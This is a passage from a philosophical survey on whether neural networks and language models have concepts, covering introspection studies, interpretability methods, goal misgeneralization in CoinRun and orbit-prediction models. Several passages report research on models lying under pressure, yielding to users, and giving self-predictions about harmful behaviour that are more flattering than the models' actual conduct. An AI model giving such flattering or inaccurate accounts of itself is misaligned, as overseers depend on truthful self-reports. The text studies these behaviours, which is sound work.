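A model can also have the right words and fail to use them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then gave them three kinds of task involving the concepts they had defined correctly:

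| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example is an instance | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an instance | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not qualify | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate for yes-or-no questions, so that random guessing would score 1. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a non-rhyming word, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

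Mancoridis and colleagues explain the problem by comparing models with people taking an exam. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define haiku incorrectly and write them incorrectly. A few good questions can therefore reveal whether a person understands the concept. Let *f* be a way of sorting every relevant statement and example into right and wrong, and let *f*\* be the correct way. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any *f* a person might hold that agrees with *f*\* on those questions also agrees with it everywhere else. If a model can agree with *f*\* on the keystone and disagree elsewhere, a human exam is not a valid test for it.

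The weak point is using definitions as keystones. Students often recite a definition and then miss an obvious instance, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Only human scores on the same tasks could show that the models' pattern of errors is unlike any human one. Producing an instance also takes skill, since someone can know what a sonnet is and still write a bad one. The psychology examples included Reddit posts that experts had labelled, and some of those labels may be debatable. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe current models.

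The classification task avoids the objection about skill. An error rate of about 28 percent is high for models that nearly always define the concept correctly. Definitions are common in training text, and a model could learn to reproduce one without connecting it to the features it uses to sort examples. Such a model would resemble Brandom's parrot in producing the right words without grasping the concept.

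### Access to internal states, or a good guess?

A model's correct description of itself as risk-seeking may draw on the internal state that guides its choices. Researchers call this privileged access. The description may instead be a guess that an observer could also make from general information about AI systems.

Some of the best evidence for privileged access comes from comparing a model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict properties of their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same data to predict those answers. When researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself also changed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3-8B and four other models, which were trained on fixed explanations of their original behaviour. After training, the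 explanations they gave matched their current behaviour better than their original behaviour.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic argues that Betley's results require privileged access. He also cites Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose between options using random weights for the options' attributes. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and because the weights were random, they could not have inferred them from general knowledge of AI systems.

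Another possible explanation for the results of Betley's experiments is that the fixed vector may simply make the idea of risk more active, so the model might say "risk-seeking" no matter who the question was about. Asking the same model to describe a stranger or another AI system would help distinguish self-knowledge from a general tendency to talk about risk. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list do not include this comparison.

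Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison for behaviour that models already had. They tested twelve models on nine evaluations, including ones for lying under pressure and abandoning correct answers when a user objects. Each evaluation had many conditions, and they measured how well different predictions correlated with the differences between conditions, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

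| Basis for the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
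| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself thus predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it produced more flattering answers. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given a description of the evaluation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger frontier models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little to what other models' behaviour could predict, but understanding the questions better could also explain this.

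This is compatible with the fine-tuning experiments, because the two kinds of study test different things. A model that always prefers gambles has one tendency to report, while a model predicting how often it will give in to a user on each of many school subjects needs a separate rate for each subject. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one answer can be present in the activations that produce it, but that a rate across many situations is not represented in any single run. When they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour better, but the training also changed it.

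Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for introspection. They hold that a model must have privileged access and also represent its own states as states, which they call second-order computation. Nobody says that a sentiment classifier introspects, even when it reads a network's activations.

They re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations on sentences about ethics. On one set of labels, simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. When they broke the link between another set of labels and the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always giving the most common answer.

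Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Lindsey, in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a concept's direction to their activations. They added a condition in which they told a model in the prompt to be obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an internal intervention in this condition too. Both models also failed to tell the two conditions apart when given a separate answer for each. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, and they do not conclude that language models lack introspection.

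Requiring second-order computation is too strict a test of whether a model has a concept. People often give sincere but mistaken reasons for their choices, and this doesn't show that they lack the concepts they mention. Similarly, a model could work out that it is risk-seeking by reading a record of its choices, as an observer would, and still have the concept of risk. Privileged access matters for the narrower question of whether the word in the model's report names the class that guides its behaviour.

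### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also try to get words from the activations without asking the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders for this purpose in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes and criticises the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a list of activations in place of a word and writes a short English description. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variance in one layer.

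The text is closer to a researcher's description than to a model's report, because a separately trained copy of the model writes it. The text doesn't have to be readable or true for the reconstruction to be accurate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries.

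Interventions give some support to the descriptions. One description of the model's activations at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

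Šekrst and Geld reply that a description can identify a state without explaining it. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words might be enough to rebuild the activations, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. In their view, the intervention in the "mouse" experiment, not the reconstruction score, shows that the word picks out a state that affects the output.

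Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how far the score depends on truth by removing claims about the input text from the descriptions. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, which is some evidence that the score depends on truth. But removing false claims related to the text also increased the error more than removing unrelated ones, so Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score depends on how close a claim is to the text. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. None of these tests covered claims about what the model was thinking.

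The two sides agree on much of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Their critics worry mainly about cases where no independent check exists, such as whether a model believes that someone is testing it. For unlabelled classes, the practical risk, as with unit 150, is that the word "airplane" may be enough to locate a feature that in fact responds to shiny tubes.

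### What a name is evidence for

A correct name is good evidence of a concept when the model can also use it in ways that training did not cover. The models that identified City 50337 could connect it with a country's food, which they could not have learned from the distances or the name alone. When a model only picks "risk" over "safety", its choice may reflect little more than a stronger association with that word. To show that the name belongs to the class guiding the behaviour, researchers could remove the relevant direction and check whether the model's choices and its description of them change together.

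How strongly a model's failure to name a class counts against its having the concept depends on what else it can do. If it sorts new cases correctly and treats paraphrases alike, it may only be failing to retrieve the name, and the sorting criterion would still credit it with the concept. A model that defines a haiku correctly but misclassifies poems fails the sorting criterion. It also does badly by the inference criterion, because it does not draw the consequences of its own definition.

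## Do features combine, support inference and allow for error as concepts do?

A thinker can do more with a concept than name a class. The combination, inference and error criteria concern these other abilities, and researchers can test the network itself for each of them even if the class has no name.

### One feature, many uses

Evans's Generality Constraint requires a thinker's concepts to combine freely with one another. To meet this constraint, a network's features should each be available to many operations in the same form, and the same operation should work on many features.

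In the country swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one replacement changed the model's answers to several different questions, which is evidence that one feature can have many uses. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes evidence that one operation can work on many features. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models answered "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital because certain layers added a particular vector to the activations. They then added the same vector in other prompts, where the model was about to name a country. "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 percent of cases, though the method failed less often for some other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense.

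These experiments don't test an important part of the criterion, the ability to form new combinations. Pairs such as "China" and "Beijing" occur together in many texts, so a model could have stored each pair as a unit, much as a sparse autoencoder can store "red circle" without separate features for red and circles. A stricter test would use pairs that were absent from training.

### Roles that any word can fill

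For this reason, Yang, Campbell and colleagues used randomly chosen words in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two complete sequences that followed a rule and a third that lacked its last word. Under the ABA rule, for example, the model should continue "moss door" with "moss" after seeing "lamp fig lamp" and "coat rain coat". Under the ABB rule, the examples would be "lamp fig fig" and "coat rain rain", and the answer would be "door". The model was right 95 percent of the time. Psychologists had earlier used such rules to study seven-month-old infants, who cannot yet talk.

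Yang and colleagues attribute this success to three kinds of attention head. Such a head can select an earlier token by one property and copy a different property from it.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads** work in early layers. At the last word of a complete sequence, such a head finds the earlier occurrence of the same word and copies its position. The activations then record that the last item repeats the first item, or the second, whatever the word is.
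2. **Symbolic induction heads** work in middle layers. At the end of the prompt, they gather these records from the complete sequences and predict which role comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads** work in later layers. They find the word that fills the predicted role in the unfinished sequence and copy it to the output.

To test this account, the researchers copied the output of a head from one prompt into another. Suppose one prompt contains "lamp fig lamp" and ends with "moss door", while the other contains "fig lamp lamp" and ends with "door moss". Both complete sequences end in "lamp", and the right answer to both prompts is "moss". If a head carries only the word, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should answer the first prompt with "door", which is wrong for both prompts.

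Each head's score was the change in the difference between two logits, that of "door" minus that of "moss". If that difference rose from −4 to 1, the score was 5. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the two words in the unfinished sequence. All three kinds of head appeared at the expected depths and positions. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left. The copying and removal tests each used just 20 prompts.

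A role such as "same as the first item" is a class with no training label, and in this task it combines with almost any word, which is close to what the combination criterion requires. But the heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. The free combination here is also a property of the roles, since a model can copy "moss" without a concept of moss. The experiment shows that a model can have a mechanism for combining things, but it doesn't show that a given feature, such as the count that guides line breaks, can be an input to that mechanism.

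### When recombination fails

Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* and found conditions in which recombination fails. In one training set, half of the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. Transformers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did almost perfectly on new prompts that kept these roles but failed on prompts that reversed them. Models with a much larger vocabulary handled both.

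A model can also answer new prompts correctly without having a reusable role. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the last word of the complete sequence, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then swapped the two averages and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. When every token could fill either role, models with 100 tokens still solved new prompts, but the swap worked only 5 percent of the time. With 500 tokens or more, it worked nearly every time. Training the 100-token models on ten rules instead of two raised their rate to 95 percent, and much longer training also raised it.

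The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the network's design, since a simple network without attention developed the same signs of a reusable role. Large language models have far more varied training data, which is a reason to expect fewer such failures. However, the small transformers reproduced only the symbol abstraction heads, so large models may apply a rule differently.

It must be possible to have a concept and still sometimes fail, because people do. They reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the human brain may also process symbols only approximately. Quilty-Dunn's thinker with too little working memory fails every time but still seems to have the concept.

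The pattern of a model's errors is more informative than their rate. If errors become more common as sequences get longer, and disappear when the model can write out its steps, the model probably has a reusable representation but cannot always use it. If the model is almost perfect on familiar pairings but fails on unfamiliar ones, the representation is probably tied to its usual setting. The 100-token models that failed on reversed roles fit the second description. By Evans's strict criterion, they would lack the concept of a role, while by Camp's graded one, they might have it to a small degree.

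### Does similarity amount to inference?

The inference criterion requires a model with the concept of a dog to infer that a dog is an animal and not a plant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for such relations in the activations that models produce from descriptions. They gave LLaMA3-70B one or more examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They treated the activations just before the answer as the model's representation of the moon. The model's answer matched the intended word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24.

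Other concepts in the prompt affected the model's answer. When the only example paired the test description with an arbitrary label, the model repeated that label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often.

Xu and colleagues then measured how similar the representations of different concepts were. The pattern of similarities became stable as they added examples. They compared this pattern with human judgements. Their baseline was FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

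| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Predicting which of three objects people choose as the odd one out | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would give 33.3 percent on the odd-one-out test, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68 percent. The model's representations did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. They also predicted human ratings of properties such as the speed of animals, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property.

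Xu and colleagues take these results to support conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. But similarity is too weak to capture inference. It is symmetrical, so "dog" is as close to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog", although being a dog implies being an animal and not the reverse. Red and green are similar because both are colours, yet something red all over cannot be green. Brandom's parrot lacked this kind of knowledge about what a concept implies and rules out.

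The results for categories and properties come closer, since one can conclude "a cheetah is fast" from "this is a cheetah". However, the researchers drew these conclusions by calculating with the activations, and Xu and colleagues accept that models may not use the same representations when they generate ordinary text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that two models can have similar patterns of similarity without responding to the same property of the input. They also doubt that language models process text in the way conceptual role semantics describes.

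Interventions would be a better test. Strengthening a feature for dogs should make the model more likely to conclude that something is an animal and less likely to conclude that it has roots. Strengthening a feature for animals should not lead it to conclude that the thing is a dog. The country swaps come closest to this, but they tested only what follows from being in France, not what being in France rules out.

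Even a complete set of inferences might not determine what a concept is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that indefinitely many networks of representations could be equally coherent, and they argue that something must connect at least some of the representations to the world. That connection could also provide a standard for whether a concept is applied rightly or wrongly.

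### Can the Golden Gate Bridge feature be wrong?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet resembles a human concept because it brings together very different presentations of the bridge and is too specific to be a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlating with a subject is not enough to make a feature a representation, since any system that predicts text well will have internal states that correlate with what the text is about. Yetman's conditions also require a representation to help cause relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers tested this by holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum. When someone then asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

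The reply also reminds Beckmann and Queloz of the error criterion, because it misapplies the name. But it is a poor example of a mistaken classification, since the researchers had forced the feature to be active. A strong response to a photograph of the similar red suspension bridge in Lisbon would be a better example. A weak response would be harder to judge, because Beckmann and Queloz think the strength of such a feature reflects how strongly the input suggests the Golden Gate Bridge, and Lisbon's bridge does suggest it somewhat.

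Calling the strong response a mistake requires a standard that does not depend on how the model responds. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the response right or wrong. Models meet this condition, but thermometers do too, so it does little to distinguish concepts from simple detectors.

Function-based theories of content, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, set a more demanding standard. On these theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which depends on why selection or learning preserved it. For example, frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. One version of the theory holds that this habit survived because those things were usually flies, which fed the frogs' ancestors. On this view, snapping at a drifting speck of dirt is a mistake, because specks of dirt do not explain why frogs have the habit.

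Training could give features functions in a similar way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection, since training tends to keep weights that reduce prediction error, as evolution tends to keep traits that help organisms survive. If training preserved the bridge feature because tracking the Golden Gate Bridge improved predictions, a strong response to Lisbon's bridge is an error. Likewise, training probably preserved unit 150's response because airplanes are common at airfields, so its class would be airplanes, and responding to a shiny tube in a factory would be an error.

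### What training selects for

It is less clear that training a language model selects for anything beyond modelling text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) presents the argument that a model's internal states are correct only to the extent that they help to model the training data. If so, their standard of correctness would not be truth, and none of them would be a belief.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* illustrates the difference with an imaginary case in which Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and the model still answers "Warsaw". The answer is correct if the model's task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to say what the capital is. The paper argues that initial training on text sets the first task, while later training on human feedback can set the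 second, because raters reject false answers for being false. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) similarly finds it hard to identify in the initial training a function that involves the world, and easier in the later stage.

However, a feature's function can differ from that of the whole model. A model that only predicts text might imitate someone who is bad at geography by first representing a country's real capital and then choosing a likely wrong answer. Truth would be the standard for its representation of the capital, though not for its output.

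Researchers could look for such features where word statistics don't match the facts. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. They could move the model's activations closer to the real relation between countries and capitals, or closer to the pattern of words, and see which change improves its predictions. Chen and colleagues ran part of this test in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' real latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming the right country. This suggests that the models use geographical information, but the researchers did not compare the effect with that of a similar change based on word statistics.

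### Whose standard is it?

A critic can accept that training sets a standard but object that the standard belongs to the trainers. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a 25-degree room is wrong because people made it to measure temperature. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses the thermometer as an example of derived intentionality, in which a state is about something only because people interpret it that way. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and feedback.

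Defenders of the function-based theory can reply that the origin of a standard does not determine whose standard it is. Frogs did not choose the conditions under which their ancestors survived, and children learn most of their words from other people. The man who thinks he has arthritis in a muscle is wrong by a standard he did not set, yet he has the concept of arthritis.

The makers of a thermometer decide what its reading stands for, but nobody decided that a learned feature in Claude 3 Sonnet should stand for a bridge. The trainers chose a target for the output, and the feature developed because it helped the model reach that target. A researcher can therefore be mistaken about what the feature represents, which would make little sense if its content depended only on people's interpretation.

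This reply convincingly defends the weaker error criterion, which requires only that an application can be wrong. It does not show that the standard matters to the model the way food matters to a frog. Freire and colleagues add that even if Millikan's theory applies to language models, it does not establish that they have mental properties. Someone who thinks that only creatures with minds have concepts would need further evidence.

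### Being wrong and noticing it

The function-based argument does not address the stronger error criterion, which requires the thinker to detect its own mistakes. During training, a separate program detects the errors, and the model does not have to represent that anything went wrong.

Beckmann and Queloz mention research suggesting that models have features for their confidence in an answer or in what they know about something. Such features could help a model avoid mistakes, but avoiding mistakes falls short of detecting them, as it does when the dolphin declines the hardest tones.

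GPT-4o came closer when it recognised that a word it had chosen for a poem did not rhyme. But the researchers had asked it to check, and the episode does not show that detecting the error improved its later rhymes, as Allen's third condition requires. To test all three conditions on the bridge feature, researchers could show a model photographs of both bridges and look for cases where the feature responds strongly to the wrong one. They could then supply conflicting evidence, such as a Portuguese road sign, without telling the model that anything is wrong. The model would meet the stronger criterion if it corrected itself and then told the two bridges apart more accurately in new photographs.

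## When does behaviour suggest a concept that the model lacks?

Suppose a network's training photographs include the Golden Gate Bridge but no other red suspension bridge. A feature for that one bridge and a feature for red suspension bridges in general would respond to the same training photographs, so researchers who describe a feature from those examples can't tell which it is. The error or reward used in training is also the same for any two classes that lead to the same answers on every training case, so the network may learn whichever is easier. People who see it succeed will tend to assume it has learned the class they had in mind.

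In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The network may seem to have a concept until someone finds a case where the cue is present but the concept doesn't apply, or the reverse.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that learns to act from rewards, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran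 to the end of the level.

A success rate alone could suggest that an agent partly grasps a goal when it doesn't. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a program that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in the way. The agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

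A third possible class involves the wall, since the coin was always next to it in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so it was not aiming for the wall.

The component that chose the moves tended to go right, but another component, the critic, had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. During training, the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and these estimates help to train the component that chooses the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate typically peaked just before the agent did so.

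These results show that the agent did not use the coin to decide where to go, though it may still have had a feature for coins.

Function-based theories of content make the case harder to describe. The agent's habit of running right survived training because it led to coins. Someone could therefore argue that the state behind this habit represents the coin's location and is wrong when the coin is elsewhere, as with the frog that snaps at a speck of dirt. On this view, the agent has a poor representation of where the coin is, rather than a good representation of "right". Both descriptions predict the same moves, so we can't tell which is correct by watching the agent.

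More varied training can separate the classes. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to follow coins anywhere.

Sometimes it is unclear which class the network should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this was a mistake only to someone who wanted it to find lines. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether researchers can predict such outcomes from how they train an agent, using more than 100 training procedures and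 over 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. If nothing else disturbs the planet, Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force give the same path, so we cannot tell from accurate predictions which of them a predictor uses.

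Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they examined how it extrapolated from small amounts of new data. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities together determine what happens next. They fine-tuned the model on each of 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on these quantities. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have given similar answers for orbits in which these quantities were similar. Instead, it often gave different answers for very similar orbits and similar answers for very different ones.

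The model also did badly when they fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the search returned the correct law every time. But symbolic regression may return a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so the five formulas are better evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws.

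For the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues could say more about which class the models had learned instead. The networks, trained to predict the next move from the moves so far, apparently grouped positions by which moves were legal next. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network that only predicts moves gains little from telling them apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. On other new tasks, the networks gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves.

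### Ellipses or forces?

The orbit model might have learned Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's force. To investigate, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside similar networks in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first identified a problem with the earlier model, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Training had only partly restored this order, so the model had a poor basis for working out the distances that Newton's law requires.

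They therefore gave their own networks continuous coordinates, for a single planet and a fixed sun. Some networks could use the last 100 positions, and others only the last two. Linear probes then looked for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. The table shows how well the probes recovered them, as *R*²:

| Quantity | Network using 100 positions | Network using 2 positions |
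|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network fits an ellipse to the past orbit and continues the curve, while the second calculates forces. The first network, which had the longer record, predicted later positions more accurately, although its representation was less Newtonian.

The probes support this conclusion but do not settle it, because the researchers did not intervene on either quantity. Some information about force is also almost unavoidable in a network that predicts well. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position at step *t* and the steps are short,

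**r**ₜ₊₁ − 2**r**ₜ + **r**ₜ₋₁ ≈ (force per unit of mass) × (length of step)²

If a network has the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately, it already contains a rough estimate of the force. This may be why the probe for force did fairly well even in the network that seems to fit ellipses.

A sudden push to the planet would be a behavioural test. Newton's law gives the new path from the planet's latest position and velocity, whereas an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still partly follow the old orbit.

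### Does failure show that the concept is missing?

One reply to such results is that the model has a different concept rather than no concept. Kepler did not have Newton's concept of gravitational force, but he did have concepts of planets and their orbits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes what an imaginary mechanical neural network from Kepler's time would need to match his understanding: an internal geometric model of motion around the sun, and rules connecting it to the angles astronomers observe. The network would learn the geometry only approximately. The reply is convincing when researchers can identify the class that the different concept picks out and test for it, as they did with legal moves in Othello. Without such evidence, the reply could be made about any model's errors, because any pattern of errors fits some class.

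A second reply is that the model does rely on a bundle of rough rules, or heuristics, but may still have the concept. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier studies that found "bags of heuristics" inside networks trained on Othello and arithmetic. Some human concepts may be no tidier. Wittgenstein argued that the things people call games share no single property, yet people still have the concept of a game. This is a good reason not to demand one neat rule for every concept. It helps less with force, because physicists use that concept to apply the same law to every planet. A model whose heuristics don't do this might have some concept related to force, but it would do badly by the inference criterion.

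Philosophers and linguists distinguish competence, what a thinker knows or is able to do, from performance, what the thinker does on a given occasion. A model may have a concept but fail a test because the format is unfamiliar. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) gives an example with networks that forecast the orbits of several planets together. Adding a planet that exerts no force on the others should not change their forecasts, but in one network it raised the mean squared error for the original planet from 5.5 to 197. When the researchers ran a frozen network separately on each pair of star and planet, an added planet could no longer affect the other forecasts, and the errors on new systems were much smaller than those of a simple baseline. The network could evidently forecast a single orbit, even though it forecast several together badly.

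Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning in the original orbit study damaged what it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment and compared several ways of recovering the force in 50 unfamiliar test sets:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 |
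| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and after training on them the model had lost some of its information about speed and distance. In a simulation of exploding stars, fine-tuning misled in the opposite way, by making networks seem to have learned physics that they hadn't. Probes on the frozen networks found almost nothing, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the extra training taught the networks the answer.

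This makes the poor force predictions much weaker evidence that the original model contained nothing like force, but it does not show that the model used force to predict orbits. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an *R*² of at most 0.83, which is below the figure that Liu and colleagues found for force in their ellipse-fitting network. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but both results are compatible with a model that contains information about force and does not rely on it. A defender of the original test can add that someone who has the concept of force should be able to apply it to a new task after a few examples. The argument that a model has an ability it failed to show is most persuasive when the ability appears under another condition, such as a more familiar format.

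### A procedure for separating the classes

The agent's reward and the orbit model's accuracy did not show which class either was using. A better test has five steps:

1. List the candidate classes, including accidental ones such as "to the right".
2. Find inputs on which they disagree.
3. Observe what the model does with those inputs, and compare it with a simple system that lacks the class in question.
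4. Locate the feature that responds to the class the behaviour suggests.
5. Intervene on the feature and check that the behaviour changes as that class predicts.

A program can help with the first two steps. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's algorithm to compare ordinary CoinRun levels with unlabelled ones where the coin had moved. The algorithm produced two possible goals, and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels.

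For the second step, researchers often have to create combinations that rarely occur naturally. Some probes are supposed to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested, but test questions usually look different from ordinary requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore varies the two properties independently, using tests written as casual conversation and ordinary requests written like exam questions. A probe that responds to testing should group these prompts differently from one that responds to format.

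Behaviour alone can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists several: the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can see everything relevant and design new environments. The procedure therefore also examines the network's internals.

The fourth step can go wrong because the direction a researcher finds depends on the examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions built from two wordings of the same concept agreed far less than directions built from separate halves of the examples for one wording. A direction should work across several wordings before anyone treats it as the model's feature for a class.

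In the fifth step, removing a feature may change nothing because other features can do the same job. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised network that swapping in one of these redundant features can still reverse a decision.

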